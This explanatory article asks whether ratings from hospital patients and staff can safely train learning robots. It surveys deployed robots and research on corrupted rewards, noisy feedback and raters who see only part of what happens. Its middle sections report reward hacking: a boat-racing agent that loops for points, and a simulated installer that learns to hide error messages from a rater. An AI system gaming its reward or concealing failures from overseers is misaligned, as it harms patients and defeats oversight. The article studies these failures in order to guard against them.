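# Learning robots that interact with hospital patients: can patients and staff be relied on to judge the results?

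## Which hospital robots learn, and where a person's rating enters

Hospital robots carry supplies, guide or talk to patients, take measurements and samples, or move a patient's body. Some are learning robots, which means that data, as well as their programmers' code, shape what they do, either before they enter service or during it. The data can come from cameras and motors, or from people, such as when a patient scores how comfortable a movement felt, a nurse corrects a robot that stopped too close to a drip stand, or a therapist shows a robot how to support a knee. A rating is a judgement of the robot's behaviour that the robot learns from, and the rater is the person who gives it.

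A wrong rating can do harm only if the robot learns from it, and the possible harm grows with the robot's contact with patients. This section therefore covers the robots in order of patient contact, starting with those that have almost none.

### Robots in use and on trial in late 2026

Delivery robots are the most established kind of hospital robot. Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm that brings medicines and laboratory samples to staff, works in more than 25 US hospitals according to its maker, Diligent Robotics (2026), which began rolling out a second version in August 2026. Diligent collects records from the whole fleet in a cloud system, uses them to train a model of hospital surroundings, and sends the result to the robots as a software update. *Nurse's Mechanical Helper*, a report on the earlier version, describes a robot that also spends its first weeks in a new hospital learning the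 layout, lifts and room numbers. Diligent's announcement doesn't describe any use of ratings in this learning. Nurses and pharmacy teams did offer opinions, which led engineers to redesign the handles for the second version, but engineers can ask a nurse what an opinion meant, which a learning algorithm usually can't do.

PYMNTS, a business news site, lists other machines of this kind, including specimen carriers at Hancock Health in Indiana and a NEURA Robotics robot that moves only empty hospital beds.

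Robots that guide and talk are mostly still on trial. The best documented is Alter-Ego, a humanoid about 120 centimetres tall built by the Italian Institute of Technology and the University of Pisa. The Maugeri hospital in Milan is testing it with patients who have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away control of the muscles. According to the University of Pisa, a clinician can see, speak and handle objects through the robot from elsewhere, or the robot can greet patients, guide them and ask them simple questions with partial or full autonomy. Boursorama's *Un robot avec sourcils et mains, à la rencontre des patients* (2026) reports that testing began in April 2026 with an operator steering the robot remotely, and that the team planned an autonomous phase for July. Staff handled all physical contact and handed out tablets themselves. By November the trial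 also covered Maugeri's Montescano site, according to La Provincia Pavese's *Un robot in ospedale*, which mentions both remote and autonomous operation, so it remains unclear whether the July phase went ahead. Sky TG24's *Health, un robot umanoide per i pazienti con SLA* (2026) reports that the first results show users accept the robot well, but these results do not establish whether anyone's care improved.

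In the Milan trial, a patient in a wheelchair enters his pain level on a screen on the robot's chest, and the figure goes straight to the nurses. The patient is judging his own body, a nurse acts on the number, and the developers describe no learning from it, so it is not a rating. It would become one if an engineer connected the screen to the robot's learning software.

Robin is a companion robot for children and older people. The Los Angeles Times' *Expper Technologies Deploys 15 Therapeutic Robots Across Southern California Dental Clinics* reports that its maker, Expper Technologies, runs more than 40 of them in clinical settings in four US states. Fortune (2025) reported that Robin was about 30% autonomous, with remote operators doing the rest, and that the company collects data at each interaction to make it more autonomous. A child who smiles at Robin may therefore be responding to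 an operator the child cannot see, which makes the smile a doubtful signal for training the software. The same caution applies to UCLA Health's *A visit from a social robot improves hospitalized children’s outlook*, because a person controlled the robot throughout that study.

In a smaller Dutch pilot, the robot did all its learning before it talked to participants. The University of Twente and the hospital Medisch Spectrum Twente prepared Furhat, a talking robot head, with websites that clinicians had checked, then let 21 patients with osteoarthritis and seven health professionals talk to it. A guide robot works in the outpatient hall of Beijing Anzhen Hospital and is one of 25 types of medical robot in clinical trials there, according to Xinhua's *A glimpse of Beijing Anzhen hospital's smart transformation* (2026).

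LOVOT, a warm, four-kilogram Japanese companion robot with more than 50 touch sensors, comes closest to changing in response to how people treat it. Gulf News' *Meet LOVOT* (2026) reports that its responses shift over time depending on how people interact with it. Its promoters are still exploring health care as a market.

Aletta, a robot from the Dutch company Vitestro, draws blood from a patient's arm. The US regulator of medical devices, the FDA (2026), authorised it in August 2026 for adult outpatients, with a trained supervisor who may watch up to three machines at once. Aletta looks for a vein with near-infrared light and ultrasound, and does not attempt a draw if it finds none suitable. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the draw stops. Infobae's *Un robot revoluciona la extracción de sangre* (2026) adds that hospitals in Europe already use Aletta and that artificial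 intelligence confirms the vein before the needle goes in. Software of that kind is normally trained before sale, and the FDA's announcement describes no learning afterwards, so Aletta does not appear to learn from patients' movements.

Norbert, a robot with a teddy bear's face, reads vital signs without contact in facilities for older people in New York and Chicago. It also talks, and Infobae's *Este robot cuida y acompaña pacientes de más de 65 años* (2026) reports that programmers added Spanish after the team noticed a lonely patient whose language nobody around her spoke. Norbert recalls earlier conversations and will ask after a patient's cat by name, but a robot can store such facts without changing the rule it uses to choose what to do.

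The robots with the closest contact move the patient's body. TWIN, an Italian leg exoskeleton, was tested at rehabilitation centres in Imola and Costa Masnaga. Espansione TV (2024) reported that a man with an incomplete spinal cord injury worked with its engineers during the design and tested it. His opinions went to people rather than to an algorithm, as did those of the nurses who disliked Moxi's handles. Wearers can tune some other exoskeletons through an algorithm, largely in research laboratories, and these are the closest that rehabilitation has to a robot that learns from its patient.

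### How a judgement changes what the robot does

*Robot Learning from Feedback*, an encyclopaedia-style entry by Broekens from the early 2010s, describes the usual mechanism, reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and repeats the ones that earn a high score. For example, a robot that walks patients to the X-ray department could try a slow, medium or fast pace.

1. The robot acts. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do in each situation, picks the fast pace.
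2. Someone judges. On arrival the patient taps five stars out of five.
3. The judgement becomes a reward, the number that the robot tries to make as large as possible. Here the software simply takes the five.
4. The policy changes. Suppose the robot's running estimate for "fast" stood at 3 and the software moves it a tenth of the way towards each new score. The estimate becomes 3 + 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 3.2. Once "fast" has the highest estimate, the robot picks it more often.

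A real walk contains many actions, so the algorithm spreads the reward back over the actions that led to it, until the value of each action approaches the total reward the robot can expect from that point on. The loop doesn't record why the patient tapped five, and she may have liked the pace or been relieved to arrive.

Timing also makes feedback hard to interpret. A reward refers to something the robot has already done, but people who teach robots also encourage, warn and point ahead, often at nearly the same time. A nurse who says "good" as the robot starts to turn may be praising the turn or urging it on. Broekens concludes that a designer cannot simply treat human feedback as reward, and lists several ways to use it. The software can add the person's signal to the reward from the task itself, R = R(environment) + R(human), so that a completed walk and a kind word both count. Or it can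 treat the signal as an estimate of value, so that the nurse's "good" is taken as a prediction about the rest of the walk. The robot therefore learns different things from the same word, depending on a design choice the nurse never sees. Broekens considered the best method an open question when he wrote. He also pointed out that people keep giving feedback after training is supposed to be over, so the robot has to learn and perform at the same time.

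Ratings come in several forms, and each loses something:

- A **score** places the behaviour on a scale. It is quick to give, but one patient's 7 may be another's 5.
- A **choice** asks which of two behaviours was better. Learning from such choices is called preference learning. It avoids the problem of differing scales, though a patient can prefer one of two unsafe walks.
- With a **correction**, a person stops the robot, pushes its arm aside or overrides it. This ties the complaint to a moment. Silence is harder to read, since a nurse who lets something pass may approve of it or may be at another bed.
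- A **demonstration** shows the robot what to do, for instance when a therapist guides a leg through a step. Broekens distinguishes copying the movement from copying its goal, which matters when the next patient's leg is stiffer.
- An **inferred signal** comes from a face, a voice or mere presence. Broekens describes software that takes a positive expression as reward and a negative one as punishment, and a museum guide robot that learned from the number of people around it. None of those visitors meant to rate anything. ALS can weaken the muscles of the face, so software that looks for smiles could misread the very patients on the Milan ward.

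### What can be wrong with a rating

Reliability is how consistently the same rater, or different raters, rate the same thing. If a robot helps a patient from bed to chair the same way twice, and she rates it 4 out of 10 in the morning and 8 in the afternoon, her ratings have low reliability. Validity is how closely a rating tracks the outcome that someone uses it to measure. An outcome is what happened to the patient, not what anyone said about it. If every patient on a ward gives a brisk walking robot top marks for safety while falls go up, the ratings are perfectly reliable but have no validity as a measure of falls.

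A learning robot copes far better with random errors in ratings than with systematic ones. Random error does not depend on what the robot did. For example, a patient with a tremor may hit the star next to the one he wanted, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Averaging reduces this error. If independent ratings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n ratings has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so 2 points falls to 0.2 after a hundred ratings. Systematic error favours some behaviours over others. Tired patients may give an extra point to a robot that ends their exercises early, and averaging ten thousand such ratings would not remove that point.

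That point may be exactly right if the hospital takes the rating as a measure of comfort, but as a measure of the exercise's value it is in the wrong direction.

### Comfort, satisfaction, safety and recovery

Patients are best placed to judge their own comfort because only they feel the pressure of a strap or the pain of a needle. Observers have to infer comfort from outward signs. Patients may still understate pain out of politeness, or be too drowsy to report it.

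Patients are also the right people to report their satisfaction, but it depends on much more than the robot. A long wait or a kind nurse can change the score, and a robot that learns from it will attribute the change to its own actions.

Safety is different because patients cannot see much of it. A patient notices a jolt or a stumble, but not how close a needle came to an artery, and she can learn almost nothing about a rare harm from one uneventful visit. In the trial of Aletta, Vitestro (2026) reported adverse events, all mild, at a rate of 0.6% among 1,633 enrolled patients, or about ten people if the rate applies to all of them. Nearly everyone in the trial could truthfully have called the robot safe, and would have said the same if the rate had been twice as high.

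The company kept its measures separate, which makes the trial a useful model even though Aletta does not learn from them. When the robot had found a suitable vein, the needle succeeded at the first attempt in 94.5% of cases. The rate of burst red cells, which can spoil a blood sample and which patients cannot see, was 0.3%. Of the patients, 90% reported similar or less pain than with a human, and 82% would prefer the robot in future or had no preference. That last figure counts indifference as a favourable answer, so a robot whose reward came from it would be rewarded even when patients had no preference.

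Recovery is the hardest thing for a patient to judge at the time. She feels the effort of an exercise within seconds, but its benefit may take weeks to appear and may need a therapist's measurements to detect. She knows better than anyone whether she can button her shirt again, but minutes after a session she has much less to go on in judging whether the robot gave her leg too much help.

Staff can see some of what patients miss. IO+'s *First AI robot clinician is tested on skills in Dutch hospital* (2026) reports that patients in the Dutch pilot found the talking robot pleasant and trusted its information, while clinicians objected that it packed too much advice into a single sentence and mispronounced medical terms. The pilot involved 21 patients and seven professionals, so it is little more than an illustration, but it shows how the choice of rater could determine what a robot learns.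 A version of Furhat that learned only from the patients' judgments would have received little feedback that could lead it to change its sentences.

The central question is therefore when, and for which of these four meanings, a hospital can rely on patients and staff to judge a robot that will change according to what they say. Direct evidence is rare, and none of the accounts from makers and hospitals cited here describes a robot in clinical service whose policy changes with patients' ratings. This is weak evidence that no such robot exists, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their training methods private, but it leaves outsiders with no results to examine. Most of the available evidence comes from neighbouring cases, such as the wearer-tuned exoskeletons or a ward trial in Florence where patients' ratings can be compared with recorded events. Each case differs from a learning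 robot at the bedside in ways that affect how far its findings apply.

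## What wrong ratings do to a robot that learns from them

Theory is the least direct evidence among the neighbouring cases. None of the theorems below is specific to hospital robots, and researchers ran the tests on simulated tasks, language models and laboratory robot arms, without patients. Theory can still show which wrong ratings a robot can overcome as it learns and which ones no number of further ratings will correct.

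### True rewards and observed rewards

Most of this theory starts from a Markov decision process, a simplified description of a task. For a robot that helps patients out of a chair, it would contain:

- **states**, the situations that can arise: seated, leaning forward, half standing, upright;
- **actions**, the things the robot can do: pull, steady, wait;
- **transition probabilities**, the chance that an action in one state leads to another, such as a 90% chance that a gentle pull brings a leaning patient upright and a 10% chance that she sits back down;
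- **rewards**, a number for each state.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A patient who tires during the session violates this assumption unless the designer includes tiredness in the state.

The robot looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a benefit that appears ten steps later counts for about a third of its value, so a robot can favour immediate comfort over slow recovery even with perfect ratings.

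The standard version assumes that the robot receives the right reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, dropped that assumption. In their corrupt-reward Markov decision process, every state s has a true reward, but the robot sees only a possibly altered version:

R(observed) = C(s, R(true))

The corruption function C depends on the state, so ratings can be accurate in one situation and badly wrong in another. One of the paper's examples is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a small lagoon, where it hit the same targets repeatedly for points and lost every race. Its observed reward in the lagoon was high and its true reward was close to nothing, which is a systematic error rather than a random one.

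### Why the robot cannot find the corruption by itself

Everitt and colleagues measured failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a robot gets than one that knows the real situation from the start. They proved that if any true reward and any corruption of it are possible, every learning method has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible method.

The proof compares two worlds that look the same to the robot. Suppose that in one hospital an exercise has a true value of 0.6 and patients rate it 0.6. In a second hospital its true value is 0.4, but the corruption turns every value x into 1 − x, so patients there also rate it 0.6. If this holds for everything the robot can do, it receives the same ratings in both hospitals and so behaves the same way. If its true reward per step is r in one hospital, it is 1 − r in the other. A policy that does well in the first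 hospital therefore does badly in the second, and the robot cannot work out which hospital it is in by collecting more ratings.

Real patients do not invert every rating, and Everitt and colleagues accepted that their first result was unsurprising because it allows ratings to have no connection with the truth. They then made the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the robot move freely and stay in any state, and making good states plentiful. Even so, they constructed cases with only two corrupt states in which a standard learner ends up losing a share 1 − 1/n of the available reward, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, that is 90%. A more careful learner, which treats ratings only as evidence about the true reward, can lose just as much.

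These are worst cases, in which the ratings are corrupted in exactly the states where the robot ends up. This would be unlikely if corruption were random, but a robot that maximises ratings moves towards the states with the highest ratings, and those include every state where the ratings are inflated.

One remedy is a quantilising robot, which picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a set threshold instead of seeking the highest. Under the same easy conditions, if a fraction f of states is corrupt, the long-run loss per step is at most 1 − (1 − √f)². This bound is about 6% when one state in a thousand is corrupt, but 53% when one in ten is. The method therefore suits rare faults, such as a broken sensor in one corridor. It would do little about a bias that affects most ratings, such as a general preference for less demanding sessions.

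### Random mistakes and the 50% limit

Random errors can defeat a robot too, if there are enough of them. Suppose a rater answers +1 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one, and errs with probability e whatever the robot did. The average feedback for a right action is then

(1 − e) × (+1) + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e

If 10% of ratings are wrong, the signal is 0.8, and if 30% are wrong, it is 0.4. At 50% the signal is zero, because the ratings are no more informative than coin tosses. Above 50% it is negative, and the robot learns the opposite of what the rater meant.

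Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, tested part of this range with a simulated teacher that judged every action. The learner had to sort objects by appearance or find its way through a maze. They ran each task 1,000 times at each error rate and recorded the number of steps by which the learner had mastered it in 99% of the runs.

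| Error rate | Steps to learn sorting | Steps to learn the maze |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | not learned | not learned |

Between 10% and 30% error, the signal halves and learning takes roughly five to six times as long. At bedside speed that is a serious problem, since every extra step is an action on somebody. Najar and colleagues shortened the learning at 30% error to 643 and 135 steps by also giving the learner instructions about what to do next, though in that test the instructions were always correct. They did not test error rates above 50%, where the reversal would occur. They also taught a real robot to sort objects, but Najar was its only teacher, and they did not vary his errors.

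The 50% figure holds only when raters make both kinds of mistake equally often. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the more general case for a method that trains language models on pass-or-fail rewards. They used a number called Youden's index:

J = (share of right answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass)

If both error rates equal e, then J = 1 − 2e, which falls to zero at the same 50% limit. A strict nurse might approve 30% of a robot's good movements and 10% of its poor ones. She would be wrong about most of the good movements, but the robot could still learn from her because J is +0.2.

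Rad and colleagues derived an equation for p, the probability that the learner gives a wrong answer:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η sets the speed of learning and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive while p lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J alone determines the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise affects only how long that takes. If J is zero, the learner drifts. If J is below zero, wrong answers spread until almost nothing else is left. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python programs under artificial noise, and its accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero. The equation also requires that the learner sometimes try the right answer, which matters for robots because ratings cannot strengthen a way of helping that the robot never uses.

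### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a robot has two ways of helping patients stand, and a session counts as a success if the patient gains strength. With method A, the robot does most of the lifting, and 40% of sessions succeed. With method B, it makes the patient work, and 60% succeed. After each session somebody approves or disapproves, and the robot moves towards the method with more approval. These figures are invented, and rehabilitation studies would have to establish how often too much help does harm.

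Start with raters who are right 80% of the time, whatever the method. They approve 80% of successes and, by mistake, 20% of failures:

- A: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% approval
- B: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% approval

The mistakes shrink the gap from 20 points to 12, but B stays ahead and the robot learns correctly.

Now let the patients themselves rate, and suppose their approval depends partly on comfort. They approve 80% of A's successes and 70% of its comfortable failures. They approve only 60% of B's tiring successes and 20% of its failures:

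- A: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 74% approval
- B: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 44% approval

The robot learns to use A. If it starts by using both methods equally, its average approval rises from 59% to 74%, while the share of sessions in which patients gain strength falls from 50% to 40%. Anyone who looked only at approval would think the robot was improving.

More data makes this worse, because each further rating adds to the robot's confidence in the wrong method. After 100 sessions with each method, the 30-point gap in favour of A is about four and a half times its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the gap. The even-handed raters' 12-point gap in favour of B is only 1.7 times its standard error. The robot therefore becomes confident in A sooner than even-handed ratings would make it confident in B.

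These patients judge better than chance by the usual test. If the robot uses both methods equally, they approve 68% of all successes and 50% of all failures, so J is +0.18. A hospital that checked ratings against outcomes session by session would find them informative and might let the robot learn from them. But the robot has to choose between A and B. If B is the right choice, patients approve it 44% of the time and approve the wrong choice 74% of the time, so J is −0.30. Ratings that are better than chance at telling successful sessions from failed ones can therefore be worse than chance at identifying the right method. A check has to compare rating errors across the behaviours that the robot can choose between.

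Can software correct the ratings afterwards? *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) contains a formula for doing so. Let a be the share of failures that raters approve and b the share of successes they reject. Then

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

In a test on language models solving mathematics problems, with artificial error rates of 10% and 20%, this correction brought results close to those of training on clean rewards. It also recovers the true success rates for the even-handed raters in the standing-up example, where a and b are both 0.2. Method A's 44% becomes 0.24/0.6 = 40%, and Method B's 56% becomes 0.36/0.6 = 60%.

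For the patients who favour comfort, the result depends on how the hospital measured the errors. Across both methods, these patients approve 50% of failures and reject 32% of successes. With those averages, the formula turns A's approval into 133% and B's into −33%, which are impossible values and put the wrong method even further ahead. With separate error rates for each method, the formula recovers 40% for A and 60% for B. But to get separate rates, someone has to find out which of A's comfortable sessions failed, and that requires measuring the outcome.

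A study of natural rather than artificial errors points to the same weakness in averages. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on software tests that let some faulty programs pass. On average, the theory of Rad and colleagues held, as J was above zero and faulty programs did not become more common. But in two of the three families of runs, they had not disappeared by the end of the experiment. Nearly half of the wrongly granted reward went to real bugs, which were concentrated in tasks that inspecting the code could have identified beforehand. A hospital robot might likewise learn well from most of its ratings but badly in one predictable kind of session, such as painful exercise.

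### Raters who see only part of what happened

The patients in the standing-up example judge the session by comfort, but they do experience all of it. A nurse may have the right standard and still miss half the session. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem of incomplete observation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the form of preference learning that companies use to train chatbots.

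The model assumes that a person comparing two sequences of events is more likely to pick the better one the more they differ in value. If she sees everything, enough comparisons reveal the value of every sequence, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. If she sees only part, she fills in the rest from her beliefs and judges what she thinks happened. Standard learning software treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it finds the policy that looks best to her, which may not be the best policy.

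Lang and colleagues defined two errors, overestimation and underestimation, as the amounts by which a sequence looks better or worse than it is. They then named two ways a policy can go wrong.

**Deceptive inflation** occurs when raters overestimate a policy more than they overestimate the best policy, and also rate it higher. For example, a nurse might watch from the doorway and rate how a robot transfers patients. When the robot works on the near side of the bed, she sees everything and correctly rates the transfer 6 out of 10. On the far side, the robot's body hides the patient's arm, which sometimes drags across the rail, so she gives a 7 to a transfer worth 4. The robot learns to work on the far side. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive, since the ratings alone are enough to produce the behaviour.

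**Overjustification** occurs when a policy reduces underestimation but also lowers the real value of what the robot does. Suppose a smooth, quiet transfer is worth 8, but the nurse can't tell whether the robot checked the straps, so she gives it 5. If the robot stops at each stage to display the checks on its screen, she sees that all is well and gives it 6. That rating is accurate, because the stops leave the patient hanging half-supported for longer and reduce the transfer's real value to 6.

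Lang and colleagues proved that when the same events always produce the same view, these two faults cover every case in which the apparently best policy differs from the truly best one. For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. If the learned policy looks better than the best one but is worse, this difference must be larger for the learned policy, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

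They tested the idea with simulated raters and a program that installs software. The program could hide error messages, and it learned to do so when the rater wasn't suspicious enough of a log with no errors in it. In another task, a rater who was too suspicious of a silent log taught it to produce long reports that nobody wanted. A hospital therefore can't solve the problem by telling nurses to be more sceptical.

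A better remedy would be software that accounts for what the rater could see. In four simulated cases, Lang and colleagues gave the software an exact description of the rater's beliefs, and in three it found the best policy when the standard method had not. They attributed one of those three successes to luck. But if a clean transfer and one with a dragged arm look the same from the doorway, the nurse's ratings show only the average value of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, so even infinitely many ratings would not show how bad the dragged arm is.

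Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, worked out when this ambiguity disappears. They model a rating as the sum of a few features' values, each multiplied by how strongly the rater believes that feature was present. If the features are the patient's comfort and effort, and the nurse always believes that they rise and fall together, the software can learn only their combined value from her ratings. If some sessions strike her as comfortable but idle and others as hard work but painful, it can solve for the two values separately. In general, her beliefs have to vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

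Lang and Forré cite an early experiment with a simulated robot hand. People watching a video approved when the hand seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. If the software could account for the raters' belief that they had seen a grasp, it could attribute their approval to grasping and not to the hand's position. The proposal is still theoretical. It needs a good model of what each rater believes, and they suggest that large AI models might supply one, but they did not test this.

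Raters' beliefs about the robot's abilities can also mislead it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives an example in which a rater prefers the shorter of two partial routes, which leaves the learner with a worse overall policy because it cannot complete the short route well. At the bedside, a therapist might approve a quick pivot from bed to chair because a skilled colleague would finish it safely, though a robot with slower balance control might not. The theory implies that raters should judge by what this robot can learn to do rather than by what an ideal helper would do. In an accompanying experiment, changing people's beliefs about the learner's abilities changed their preferences.

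Finally, a rater can see everything and still misjudge what will follow. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this error from partial observation. For example, a patient who rates an exercise straight after the session has to predict its later effects. A camera with a better view would help the nurse in the doorway, but it wouldn't improve this patient's rating. She would have to rate the exercise later, or be shown its likely consequences first. *RLHS* takes the second approach, using simulated consequences.

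### Checking feedback against another reward

If a robot cannot detect wrong ratings from the ratings alone, a second source of information might help. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, presents an algorithm based on this idea, called REPaIR. It assumes that the robot receives both a task reward, which arrives rarely but is always correct, and frequent feedback on single actions, which may be wrong in some situations and right in others.

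1. The robot carries out one complete attempt at the task. It records each state, action and piece of feedback, and adds up the task reward.
2. For every recorded combination of state, action and feedback, it stores the highest total reward of any attempt that contained it.
3. It turns this into a trust score between 0 and 1. For positive feedback, trust = (best total for this combination − lowest stored total) / (highest stored total − lowest stored total). For negative feedback, trust is 1 minus that figure.
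4. If trust reaches an upper threshold, the robot keeps the feedback. If trust is at or below a lower threshold, it reverses the feedback, so that praise counts as criticism. In between, it ignores the feedback.
5. The robot's ordinary learning software then uses the revised feedback.

Suppose the standing-up robot's task reward came from a measured gain in strength, and its stored session totals ran from 0 to 100. A patient praises a full lift, but the best session with that lift scored only 20, so the robot's trust in the praise is 0.2. This lies between 0.05 and 0.85, two of the thresholds that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used, so the robot ignores the praise. If the best session had scored 0, trust would be below the lower threshold and the robot would count the praise against the lift.

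The researchers tested REPaIR on a simulated task of placing four objects in one bin and two in another. They varied the share of situations with correct feedback from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points. They added REPaIR to three existing learning methods and compared each combination with the original method at ten levels of built-in trust in the feedback. For two of the methods, REPaIR matched or beat most of those ten settings at five of the six levels of feedback quality, and for the third it did so at all six. When all the feedback was correct, REPaIR did significantly worse than between 30% and 60% of the settings because it discarded good feedback.

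REPaIR did less well against a robot that ignored feedback altogether, beating it only when feedback was correct in at least 60% of situations, or 80% for one of the methods. When most of the feedback was wrong, filtering it had no clear advantage over not collecting it.

In one trial, a real robot arm had to grasp a cup. The feedback came from a camera that lost sight of the cup when the gripper blocked its view, and the task reward depended on whether the gripper had closed on something. REPaIR had the highest average score, 1,788 against 1,680 and 1,027 for two settings of the method without it. With only five runs each, the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). No person gave feedback in any of these tests, so they are weak evidence of how REPaIR would handle human mistakes.

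Everything in REPaIR depends on the task reward. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues say so, citing a proof by Everitt and colleagues as the reason. Suppose a hospital used patients' end-of-session satisfaction as the task reward because strength takes too long to measure. Sessions with a full lift would earn the highest totals, and praise for the lift would get a trust score near 1. A therapist's objection to the lift would get a trust score near 0, and the robot would treat it as approval.

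Even with a good task reward, the algorithm has another weakness for hospital use, because it rates an action by the best attempt that ever included it. This did no harm in the simulated sorting job, where the same action always had the same effect. But a way of lifting that usually goes well and occasionally injures a shoulder would have an excellent best attempt, so praise for it would keep its high trust score even after an injury.

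### Why agreement does not reveal a shared error

Hospitals could also ask more people. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of the true value, an error that all raters share, and a personal error. The difference between two raters' scores depends only on their personal errors, because the true value and the shared error cancel out. Agreement among raters is therefore evidence only about personal errors. For example, ten patients who all dislike effort will agree closely about a robot that spares them effort, even if they all rate it too highly.

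Averaging ratings doesn't remove an error that the raters share, and majority voting can amplify it. In the standing-up example, one patient approves a comfortable failure 70% of the time. If five patients with the same preference for comfort judge each session independently and the majority decides, that figure rises to 84%. Overall approval of method A rises from 74% to 88%, and approval of B slips from 44% to 43%. The majority's verdicts are steadier than one patient's, but they favour the wrong method more strongly.

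Everitt and colleagues considered a learner that can find out about one state while it is in another, so that it has several independent reports on the same state. If at most q sources are corrupt, the learner can recover the true reward provided that each state has more than 2q reports. With five reports and no more than two bad ones, for instance, at least three good reports will agree and outnumber the bad ones. The learner has to know q or some similar limit, because otherwise it cannot tell a world with no corruption from one in which every source is corrupt in the same way. They had faulty sensors in mind, and thought that mistaken human evaluations probably needed different assumptions. Patients on one ward may share pain, fatigue, gratitude and the same view of the robot, so there is no good reason to assume that only a minority of them will be wrong.

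The other route they proved is a source known to be safe, and one is enough for any state it covers, however many of the others are wrong. For the robot that helps patients stand, this source could be a strength test by a therapist who does not know which method the robot used. With just 100 tested sessions for each method, B's true lead of 20 points would be nearly three times its standard error. Another 10,000 ratings from the patients who prefer comfort would strengthen the mistaken case for A.

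## Laboratory experiments on how people rate robots

In experiments, people's ratings of the same behaviour change with what the learner did earlier, how long they have been watching, and whether the system asked for the rating or they chose to give it. The worked examples so far left out these changes and assumed that a patient approved 70% of one method's comfortable failures, whatever the robot had done the day before. Most of the experiments had healthy volunteers rate a simulated robot, so they are only indirect evidence about patients.

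### The same step, rated three ways

In an early test, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) hired online workers to train a cartoon dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*). After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that included treats and praise on one side and scolding and a mild electric shock on the other.

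The researchers scripted the dog's behavior. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds it respectively walked straight through the green, took a safe detour, or took the shortest safe route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so the first step of that round was the same for every worker and only the dog's past differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
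|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Individual ratings varied a lot. The difference between the first group and the others was statistically reliable, but the difference between the last two could be chance. People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues argued that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

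A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V is the return it can expect if it behaves as usual from state s onward. The rater is in effect scoring how much better or worse the action is than the learner's usual behavior.

Suppose a robot helping a patient stand can lift roughly, adequately or smoothly, and that these lifts are worth 2, 5 and 8 (invented values). A nurse who rates by advantage subtracts the worth of the robot's usual lift from that of the current one. If the robot usually lifts roughly, an adequate lift gets 5 − 2 = +3. Once it usually lifts smoothly, an adequate lift gets 5 − 8 = −3 and a smooth one gets 8 − 8 = 0. Software that treats these ratings as each lift's fixed worth would average the +3 and −3 and value an adequate lift at zero, the same as a smooth one. The researchers reported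 that TAMER, an older learning method, can unlearn a good behaviour in a similar way, because people stop praising what they have come to expect.

The COACH algorithm treats human feedback as an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse an action is than the robot's current behaviour. Praise makes the recent action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Its developers used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot.

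COACH depends on the rater having watched the learner long enough to know how it normally behaves. That is reasonable for one trainer and one robot, but on a ward the robot learns some of its habits from patients who have since gone home. A patient meeting it for the first time doesn't know how it usually behaves, and may compare it with the nurse who helped her the day before. She might rate a lift −3 when the night nurse would rate the same lift +3.

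### Standards that move while people are rating

Even a single rater may not judge the same learner by a consistent standard. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined scores that 50 people had given to software learning three simulated tasks: bowling, finding treasure and hide-and-seek. Each person had scored the software continuously, between −1 and 1, for five or ten minutes per task. Ji and Chen used an image-recognition model to map the clips so that similar-looking ones were close together. In the two longer tasks, neighbouring clips often had very different scores. Scores also differed widely within pairs of nearly identical clips that they picked from different moments of the same session. They attribute this to people rewarding a beginner for exploring and later expecting it to make progress.

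The explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is plots, with no statistical test. An inattentive rater would also produce scattered colours. Two clips can look alike and still deserve different scores, for example when the software searches an empty corner for the second time.

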